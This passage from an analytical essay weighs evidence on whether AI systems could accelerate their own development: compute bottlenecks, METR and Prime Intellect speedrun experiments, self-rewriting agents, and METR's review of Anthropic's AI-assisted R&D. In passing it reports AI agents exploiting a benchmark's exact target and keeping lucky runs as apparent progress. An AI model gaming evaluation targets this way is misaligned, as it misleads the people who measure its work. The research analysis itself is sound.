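With one unit each of labour and experiments, output is 1. If labour rises to 10 while experiments stay at 1, the effect on output depends on σ. When σ is 0.5, the two inputs are complements, and output rises only to 1.8. Even unlimited labour would never bring it above 2. When σ is 2, the inputs are substitutes, and output reaches 4.3. With 100 units of labour, output is 1.98 when σ is 0.5 and about 30 when σ is 2.

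Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to self-improvement on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the need for experiments doesn't change the earlier condition that progress accelerates if r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so with equal weights r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, extra thinking eventually stops helping, and progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. But a constant number of human researchers would then also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

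They then try to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They look at how the companies respond when computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies buy much more computing power per employee, computing power can probably replace some of the employees' work. If the companies barely change the ratio, they probably need both.

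Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ depends heavily on how they measure computing power. When they count ordinary computing power, σ is 2.58, which makes thinking and computing strong substitutes. When they instead count how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the latest models, σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more of these large experiments.

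The results differ because computing power became cheaper while the latest models became much larger. The price of a given amount of computing power fell sharply relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. This suggests that computing power can replace researchers. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of running an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on computing, which suggests that they couldn't do without these experiments.

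Both versions have problems. If ordinary computing power were the right measure, taking the size of the latest models into account shouldn't have changed σ, but σ changed completely. The second version depends on data that Whitfill and Wu didn't have. Based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This makes the number of large experiments constant over time, and they admit that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true number changed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training in 2024. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap makes the assumption hard to trust.

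Whitfill and Wu report that their checks on the data all give similar results. But one check, which changes how they calculate the price of computing power, lowers their first estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The new estimate is below 1, but close enough to it that the true value could be on either side. With so few observations, it seems best to treat σ as unknown.

### Ways around the shortage

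A σ below 1 doesn't necessarily rule out a large acceleration. With equal weights, unlimited labour can raise output by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5 but about 30 when it is 0.83. Davidson makes this point about software progress in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, using a σ of 0.83. AI might therefore improve a great deal before progress hits the limit.

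He also has a reason to doubt that σ is very low. AI companies have changed the ratio of computing power to researchers by orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, a shortage of one should have brought progress almost to a halt, and it hasn't. But this argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of large experiments, which may have changed much less because the models grew along with the computers.

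Better software could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson point out that past improvements in algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If doubling efficiency let a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, output would double whatever the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same improvement also makes the next model more advanced, so an experiment at that model's scale needs as many chips as before.

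Which side is right depends on the purpose of the experiment. If the designer with 1,000 chips wants to know whether a new idea works in a model that uses its whole training budget, the test takes the same number of chips however efficient the software has become. If testing the idea only requires a model as good as last month's, more efficient software lets the designer run the test on fewer chips.

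The most promising way to replace experiments with thinking is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict how a large model will behave from tests that use a thousandth of the computing power, they can run a thousand tests in place of one. Whitfill and Wu assume that AIs doing research are no better at this than people. If each new AI designer were better at it than the last, the number of useful experiments would grow even on fixed chips, and the shortage of computing power might never stop progress. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, but that it is unclear how well this works for the largest ones.

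Time is harder to save. Large training runs can take three months or more, so a designer with one month per step can't complete a run that long. It could train a smaller model, keep improving an existing one, or find a more efficient way to train. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much improvement these alternatives allow.

### More copies or a smarter designer?

If AI systems could do research as well as people at today's running costs, OpenAI could run millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that the company can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, although the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

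It is unclear how much faster AI researchers would make progress. Suppose they replace 2,000 human researchers and the workforce grows 10,000-fold. If research speed scales with the size of the workforce raised to the power λ, and λ is 0.5, research becomes 100 times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a formula in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, because researchers take on the most easily divided tasks first. Under that formula, the growth rate little more than doubles.

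We can't easily tell from past data which formula is better, because nobody has ever expanded a research field 10,000-fold within a few years. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the usual models leave out a limit on how far research can be split into tasks that people or AIs can do at the same time. Epoch AI warns that even with millions of AI researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

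Faster researchers have less to coordinate, but their experiments take as long as before. If a round of research takes 10 days of thinking and 20 days of experiments, thinking 10 times as fast shortens it only from 30 days to 21.

Running more copies of a designer, or running it faster, may not help with a problem it can't solve. Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the usual equations, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about mediocre researchers and a genius. If they are right, improvements in quality are worth more than the efficiency models imply, and a designer that puts all its effort into running more copies could be wasting its budget.

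Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks. AI can improve by learning to do more of them, which he calls capability, or by doing the same tasks with less computing power, which he calls efficiency. A lasting acceleration requires both. If AI becomes more efficient but can't learn the remaining tasks, the human researchers who do them limit the pace of research. With his preferred value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, an AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most sixfold, even if it does them instantly and for free. If it can do 90 per cent of them, the maximum is about 370-fold. If AI instead learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to be divided among more and more tasks.

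He estimates the returns to research at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both have to exceed 1, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. After allowing for uncertainty, both exceed 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations. He doesn't treat this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the data are poor and the model omits shortages of computing power for experiments and training. The model also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because it still counts doing a task better the same as doing it more cheaply.

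Cunningham and colleagues combine two older sets of results to estimate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is worth roughly as much as 16 to 35 per cent more computing power for running the AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so by this measure one copy of the newer model would be worth between 11 and about 120 copies of the older one. That may be reasonable when both models can do a task and a program can pick out the best of many attempts. But if Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't solve a research problem at all, 120 copies of it might do no better than one.

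## How much more do stronger AI models achieve on the same research budget?

The historical record can't show what a better designer would add, but researchers have been testing this with AI models since 2023. In some experiments, they give different models the same problem and budget.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an early experiment. It starts with an "improver", a short program that takes some code and a way of scoring it, then prompts a language model for better versions. The researchers ran the improver on its own code, then ran each new version on itself. They scored each version by how well it improved programs for another task, assuming that a program good at improving other code would also be good at improving itself. The improver got better with a stronger language model but not with weaker ones. The language model never changed, so the experiment covers only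 the scaffold, the code around the model, where Ord expects gains to run out soonest.

In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, at several time budgets. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and they did better than people when time was short. People gained more from extra time and were ahead when both had 32 hours in total.

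METR (2026) has since defined a measure, the "expenditure horizon", based on the point where the two curves cross. It is the amount of money at which an agent and people make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a large modern one. Every entry must reach the same accuracy on the same eight chips, but contributors can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records, a few of them with help from AI, and cut the training time 33-fold, from 45 minutes to less than two.

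METR estimates that this took about 1,650 hours of human work. Until record 19, each 1 per cent improvement cost about $200, because contributors were mostly importing techniques that others had already developed. Since then, each 1 per cent has taken about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. These figures are rough because they rest on interviews with two leading contributors about six records, and on an AI judge whose estimates agreed only weakly with the contributors' own.

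The cost of cutting training time by a further 1 per cent barely changed as that time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, this would put β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at about zero. But the two contributors said that the remaining ideas were getting harder to find while their own tools and intuitions were improving. The cost may therefore have stayed steady because ability and difficulty rose together, and METR doubts that it would stay steady over a wider range.

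METR then had six AI models start from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the model and 32 chips for experiments. Because training times vary by chance, METR re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

| Model | Speed-up after re-testing | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |
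| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| GPT-5.2 and a sixth model | above zero | $600 or more |
| GPT-5 | none | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |

The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, spent thousands of dollars on this problem without finding a real improvement. They appeared to make progress only because they had selected runs that scored well by chance. The newer models did find real improvements.

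Even the best result is small. By METR's estimate of human costs, people could achieve an improvement of about 4 per cent for $10,000. The competition's maintainer would accept only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, which leaves roughly 0.9 and 0.5 per cent. Some of the rejected changes exploited the exact target, for example by stopping training as soon as the model reached it. Some of the changes the maintainer would accept were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and unlikely to help much with other models.

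The expenditure horizons are less certain than the ranking of newer models above older ones. If 1 per cent costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. Experiments used 70 to 90 per cent of the money in most runs. METR thinks a more economical set-up would make the agents cheaper but probably wouldn't raise their largest speed-up by much.

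A model may also have memorised the answers. In earlier runs that started from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the competition and applied improvements that people had made later. METR therefore moved the start to record 78 and checked that none of the models had knowledge of later records. In an earlier note, METR (2026) warned that methods for training such a small model may not matter for models a thousand times larger, and that this kind of training is only one part of AI research. It suggested that PostTrainBench, in which agents try to improve a given model's score on a given benchmark, could help cover other parts.

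### One day with the same eight chips

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by the computing provider Prime Intellect, is the largest comparison of designers so far. It covers 153 runs by 18 models on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps rather than seconds. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. Each run had eight chips and no internet access.

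Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about a day, and continued only the most promising. The final results therefore come from runs of very different lengths, and the fairest comparison is at 24 hours. The table shows how many steps some of the models had saved by then and by the end of their runs.

| Model | Steps saved in 24 hours | Steps saved in the end | Length of run |
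|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 564 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 370 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 155 | 316 | 5.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 248 | 6.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 272 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 56 | 1.1 days |
| Kimi K2.7 | 50 | 50 | 1.6 days |

In a day, Opus 5 saved 2.2 times as many steps as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol 2.3 times as many as GPT-5.5, and Kimi K3 about three times as many as Kimi K2.7. These ratios are imprecise, because two runs of the same model can end up about 54 steps apart after a day. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 could easily be luck, but the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 is probably too large to be luck. METR's experiment also ranked Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5, which mildly supports the order of those two.

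Whether a somewhat better designer makes a much larger improvement depends on how much better Opus 5 is than Opus 4.8, and there is no agreed scale for this. If Opus 5 is 10 per cent more capable, the steps saved grew as roughly the eighth power of capability, but if it is twice as capable, the power is only about 1.2.

All the models also started from the same 3,290 steps, so the results show how ability grows from one designer to the next, but not how much harder the problem gets as improvements accumulate. In a true second round, Opus 5 would start from the 3,180 steps that Opus 4.8 had reached. If it still reached 3,045 steps, its gain would be 135 steps instead of 245, compared with 110 for Opus 4.8. It might do better because of its head start, or worse because Opus 4.8 would already have found some of the same improvements.

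According to Prime Intellect, almost all the models found similar improvements, none fundamentally new, but the best were much better at running experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, or after their own code crashed. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests, kept small gains that might add up, and went back to old ideas after changing the rest of the method. Fable 5, for example, tested pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together.

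Prime Intellect also compared the models after equal numbers of experiments, and their ranking barely changed. A better designer can therefore learn more from the same number of experiments, at least when each one is small. Computing power doesn't seem to have been the main limit for people in METR's version of the speedrun either. One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Neither finding shows whether better thinking can replace experiments when a useful one takes thousands of chips.

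Progress near the record takes much more compute. In May 2026, Prime Intellect ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the same problem for two weeks (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*). The agents used about 14,000 chip-hours, and Opus 4.7 got to 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the human mark of 2,990. Three months later, Opus 4.8 saved 110 steps from the easier starting point in fewer than 200 chip-hours. Prime Intellect also cites Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, a test in which agents had 2.7 days on eight chips without the internet. They recovered less than 10 per cent of the progress that people had made in five months.

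### Larger gains from easier starting points

The largest improvement between models comes from an Anthropic test in which models try to make a small AI's training code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

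Every model has the same goal and correctness checks, but an equal budget would also require the same limits on time, computing power and number of attempts. Without those limits, part of the jump from 3 to 52 could come from Mythos Preview working longer or trying more solutions. The result is good evidence that newer models can achieve far more on this task, but weaker evidence of how much more they achieve with the same resources.

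The size of the jump also depends on whether we compare the speed-ups directly or count doublings. Mythos Preview's speed-up of 52 is about 17 times as large as a speed-up of 3, but it is only about 3.6 times as many doublings (5.7 compared with 1.6).

The starting code had much room for improvement, since a person could make it four times as fast in a working day. In the speedrun, the same person might need two days to gain 1 per cent. A model that makes unoptimised code 52 times as fast could still struggle to improve code that experts have worked on for two years.

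Anthropic reports another large gain, but the budgets were clearly unequal. Two human researchers spent about a week studying whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent, but they worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing power. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

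In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran an experiment called autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edited the training code of a small language model. Every trial had the same budget of about five minutes on one chip. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked in combination, making training about 11 per cent faster. Karpathy had worked on this code himself without finding these changes, though he didn't consider them groundbreaking. The experiment used only one agent, so it can't show how much more a better one would have achieved, or what the same agent would have found in another two days.

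### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty answer that it would probably have found much less. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can reach only the lower branches, while the person can reach the whole tree.

Suppose the robot can reach only 40 of the tree's 100 apples. It picks 25 in the first month, 9 in the second and 3 in the third. A person working alone picks 9 or 10 in the first month and slightly fewer each month after that. After five months, each has picked just over 39 apples. After ten months, the person has picked 63 and the robot has picked 40.

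In general, if h is the share of the apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is:

h · e^(−ux − vy) + (1 − h) · e^(−ux)

Here x is the amount spent on people and y is the amount spent on the robot, while u and v are their respective rates of finding apples. The first term covers the low branches, where both can pick, and the second covers the high branches, where only people can. In the example, h is 0.4, u is 0.1 and v is 1. Spending more on the robot shrinks the first term but doesn't affect the second.

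A large first gain is therefore a poor predictor of later ones. The robot that picked 25 apples in a month can't pick 300 in a year, because there are only 40 to find. A second robot wouldn't help much either, because it would be looking for the same 40. This differs from the models in which doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research workforce.

An agent's results also depend on its starting point. It will look much more impressive on code that only people have worked on than on code where another agent has already made the easy improvements. By record 78, the speedrun included at least one improvement made by AI, so METR's results may slightly understate what the models could do with code that only people had improved.

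A new, more capable model finds improvements that the old one couldn't. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each new generation to bring a burst of progress, followed by a stall. If companies release models quickly enough, the bursts could look like smooth growth.

They then let the robot grow by eating the apples it picks. Suppose each apple adds half a centimetre to the robot's reach and each centimetre of the tree holds three apples. If the robot picks 10 apples, it can reach 5 centimetres higher and pick 15 more, which then let it pick about 22 more. If each centimetre holds only one apple, the first 10 apples lead to 5 more and then 2.5. Growth is self-sustaining only if the apples per centimetre multiplied by the centimetres gained per apple is greater than 1. This product plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile.

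The paper presents this as a proof of concept and doesn't measure how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current models. Its picture of a robot that stops at a fixed height is also too simple for some of the results. In METR's experiment, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made roughly the same additional gain each time their spending doubled, well into the thousands of dollars. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and then about 37 a day for more than a week, so its progress slowed sharply, as the paper's model predicts, but didn't stop.

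### Agents that rewrite agents

In all of these experiments, the agents improve something other than themselves, but some research groups have had agents work on the code of other agents, or on their own. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps a collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code, uses tests instead. Later systems choose which agents to build on by how well their descendants do, or let the agents rewrite the procedure that proposes the changes.

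These systems typically judge an agent by a stand-in for its ability to improve itself, such as its skill at ordinary programming. Srikanth and colleagues of Weco AI test research ability more directly. In their system, AIDE², one agent proposes a change to the code of a second agent, which then works on a set of AI research tasks. Every version of the second agent gets the same amount of money for each task, and the system keeps a change only if it improves results on data the second agent never sees.

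In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 changes and kept seven. Those seven raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used to select changes, although an earlier version did better than the final one on two of them. Two further runs produced only two and four improvements.

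AIDE²'s successes became rarer, with the first two coming in its first six attempts and the other five taking 79 more. One would expect this from a designer of constant ability working on a problem that gets harder. The designer was constant here because the engineers' agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed every change, and the agent being improved never took over the design work.

*RSI-Opt* (2026) has a similar limitation. It improves agents that train AI models, and each generation inherits the tools and procedures of earlier ones. But the language model and the instructions for making improvements stay fixed. The paper also notes that isolating the benefit of inheritance would require a comparison with independent attempts on the same budget.

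### When the successor takes over

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let an AI system redesign itself, and each new version that runs properly becomes the next designer. The system starts as Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small language model, with a very basic harness. It can rewrite its harness, retrain its model, or do both. Each experiment has ten rounds of up to three hours.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to get better at using knowledge, without telling it which test they would use. It started at 82 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and reached 85 per cent after rewriting its harness. The new version then wrote 48 training examples, retrained the model on them and reached 88 per cent. Both gains were 3 percentage points, so the new version improved the score by no more than the original had.

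This evidence is too limited to establish linear growth. The second gain came from a different kind of change, and nobody tested whether the original system could have made that change equally well. The final version's score on graduate-level science questions also fell from 65 to 53 per cent, and it completed fewer computer tasks. It may therefore not be a better designer, even though it improved on one test.

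In another experiment, Qu and colleagues let the system choose what to improve. It rewrote its harness once, which raised its score on the science questions from 65 to 73 per cent. The new version then took over and worked for most of the remaining time, but produced no version that replaced it.

The researchers also replaced the small self-improving system with two much stronger outside designers, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and gave them the same 30 hours. When the goal was better use of knowledge, the small system added 6 points, Sol added 4.6 and Astra added nothing. When the goal was completing computer tasks, the small system added 2.2 points, while both stronger designers made performance worse.

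The designers worked for different amounts of time, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that better designers make larger improvements. In the knowledge experiment, the small system worked for nearly 28 hours, Astra for about five and Sol for just over one. Sol improved the system much more per hour. METR's agents also tended to stop too soon, so METR prompted them to continue. Each result in *RSI-Env* comes from a single run, and the 2.2-point difference on the computer tasks is only two tasks out of 89.

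A more informative experiment would give the old designer and its successor the same system to improve and the same budget. Srikanth and colleagues tried this in their "ignition test". They took the best agent from the first 50 steps of their eight-day run, made it the designer, and compared it with the engineers' agent that had designed it. Each started from the same code and had three runs of 50 steps.

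The successor and its designer did almost equally well, with average scores of 0.780 and 0.782. The successor got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for its designer, so it may have been faster. But three runs each were too few to tell, and the researchers considered further runs too expensive.

The best comparisons between models suggest that a stronger designer achieves more from the same starting point, sometimes two or three times as much. None of these experiments, however, has followed a series of successors over many steps, giving each designer the same budget and comparing it with its predecessor. The only direct test of whether a successor designs better than the system that built it was inconclusive.

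## Is AI speeding up its own development, and could that sustain itself?

AI companies use each model to help build the next, so they already have the long series of designers and successors that the experiments lack. But no company holds its budget fixed. Each hires people and buys chips while its models improve, so a larger gain from one model to the next may come entirely from the extra people and chips. Outsiders rarely see the records needed to tell whether a better designer contributed.

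METR saw some of those records in 2026. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their assessment on 5 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had access to scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and records of spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff.

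METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The most concrete evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

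METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that figure very uncertain. If the rate of progress has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI, so that help makes progress about two-thirds faster (2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67).

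Most of this help comes from AI assisting researchers, so the designer at Anthropic is still a group of people working with AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI's fully autonomous contributions have mattered less so far, though METR saw signs that they would soon matter more.

METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of ideas, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

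Readers cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

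There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement here. It accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also criticised its host, Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the team is unlikely to have read ambiguous data wishfully.

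### How firm is the factor of two?

Any claim of acceleration depends on where the old period ends and the new one begins. *Over eight months of progress in two* illustrates this with scores that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview and earlier models. If the new period begins with Opus 4.5, growth on Anthropic's index rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it begins with Opus 4.6, the same scores show growth rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second factor is larger because Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 and came out only two months later, and one large jump greatly affects a trend that short.

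METR had more models to work with, including three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which makes the single-jump explanation much harder to defend. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, which Anthropic had reported with its Haiku 5.5 model, to METR's 1.9.

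METR points out two reasons the estimate could still be too high. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on those than on others. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast. The factor of 1.9 also relies on the assumption that a point on the index means as much at today's level as it did two years ago.

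But for AI progress as a whole to become twice as fast, the part that researchers control must speed up by more than that. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more data. Suppose the share from algorithms is 70 per cent and the other 30 per cent continues at its old pace. Algorithmic progress would then have to become about 2.4 times as fast to double the total, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 2.4 is roughly 2.

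### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have published many figures of their own. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In another Anthropic comparison, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 Claude models.

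Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover the whole research process. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divides its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. Claude led 26 per cent of the work, weighted this way, under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated this trend to project that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months is a short period to extrapolate from, and the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

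OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Two months earlier, the company had reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues treat this growth as a sign of how valuable these models have become.

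These figures show that AI does far more of the work than it did a year ago, but they don't show how much faster the work gets done. A 100-fold increase can start from almost nothing. Similarly, if AI did 26 per cent of the research instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. (People also use AI for the tasks they lead, so the real effect could be larger.)

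The most dramatic claims come from surveys that ask staff how much more productive AI makes them. In one survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. By October 2026, according to The Indian Express, users of the company's most capable internal model reported a gain of about 12-fold, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

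People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer tools do speed programmers up, but also that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

A survey can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used one to support its conclusion that the risks from automated research were low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's case relied heavily on this survey, which covered only 16 people. METR (2026) objected to its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

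Even an accurate measure of one researcher's productivity would not directly measure the company's progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is only one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of progress.

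Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled output per researcher. If, for example, code and everything else contribute equally to research, and output is the geometric mean of the two, then eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

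| What becomes faster or larger | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Work of staff using the newest internal model | about 12 times | Informal polls at Anthropic |
| Code merged per day | 8 times | Anthropic's records |
| Work of staff using Mythos Preview | about 4 times | Survey at Anthropic |
| Total output of a researcher | more than 2 times | Kwa, from the quantity of code |
| Capability progress on well-specified tasks | about 2 times | METR's assessment |

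The estimates are smaller for the whole company's progress than for one person's work, so a 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company may both be roughly right, although the polls are probably too high as well.

### Why twice as fast isn't self-sustaining

Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 15 points a year, and AI assistance then doubles this to 30. If later models are no more helpful in research, or their extra help only offsets harder problems, the index keeps rising by 30 points a year, which is faster than before but no longer accelerating. In a self-sustaining acceleration, each better model speeds up research further, and the yearly gains might be 30, 40 and 60 points. A single doubling is consistent with both patterns, so it can't show whether the acceleration will sustain itself.

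Cunningham and colleagues require the acceleration to continue without any growth in outside inputs, such as people and chips. Staff at the leading companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. METR ruled out an *acceleration* in the growth of training compute, but training compute still grew. On a fixed budget, Anthropic would lose the progress that comes from larger training runs and would have no new staff or chips to offset the rising difficulty of research.

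The speed-up could also be what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", a temporary acceleration in the parts of the work that AI is good at. If AI can optimise only half the computation in a training run, for example, efficiency can at most double. Some processes also have a natural ceiling. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient on that chip. Progress looks rapid while such gains last, then slows unless AI becomes useful for the remaining work.

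The acceleration might sustain itself in some skills and not in others. An AI that became steadily better at optimising training code could keep speeding up its own development without getting much better at work whose results are hard to check. Since Anthropic's index mainly measures tasks that are easy to check, this narrow acceleration would probably appear there as faster progress in general capability.

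Money creates another feedback loop. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. This could keep progress accelerating at a company whose research loop is too weak to do so alone. But it works by increasing the budget, so it can't help a designer limited to the same 1,000 chips every month.

### A loop with three links

Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement around the loop. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort leads to more efficient algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the three numbers multiply to more than 1:

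returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The paper uses its rough estimate of 1 for r, the returns to research. At that value, each doubling of efficiency makes further progress so much harder that research effort must also double to keep the growth rate steady.

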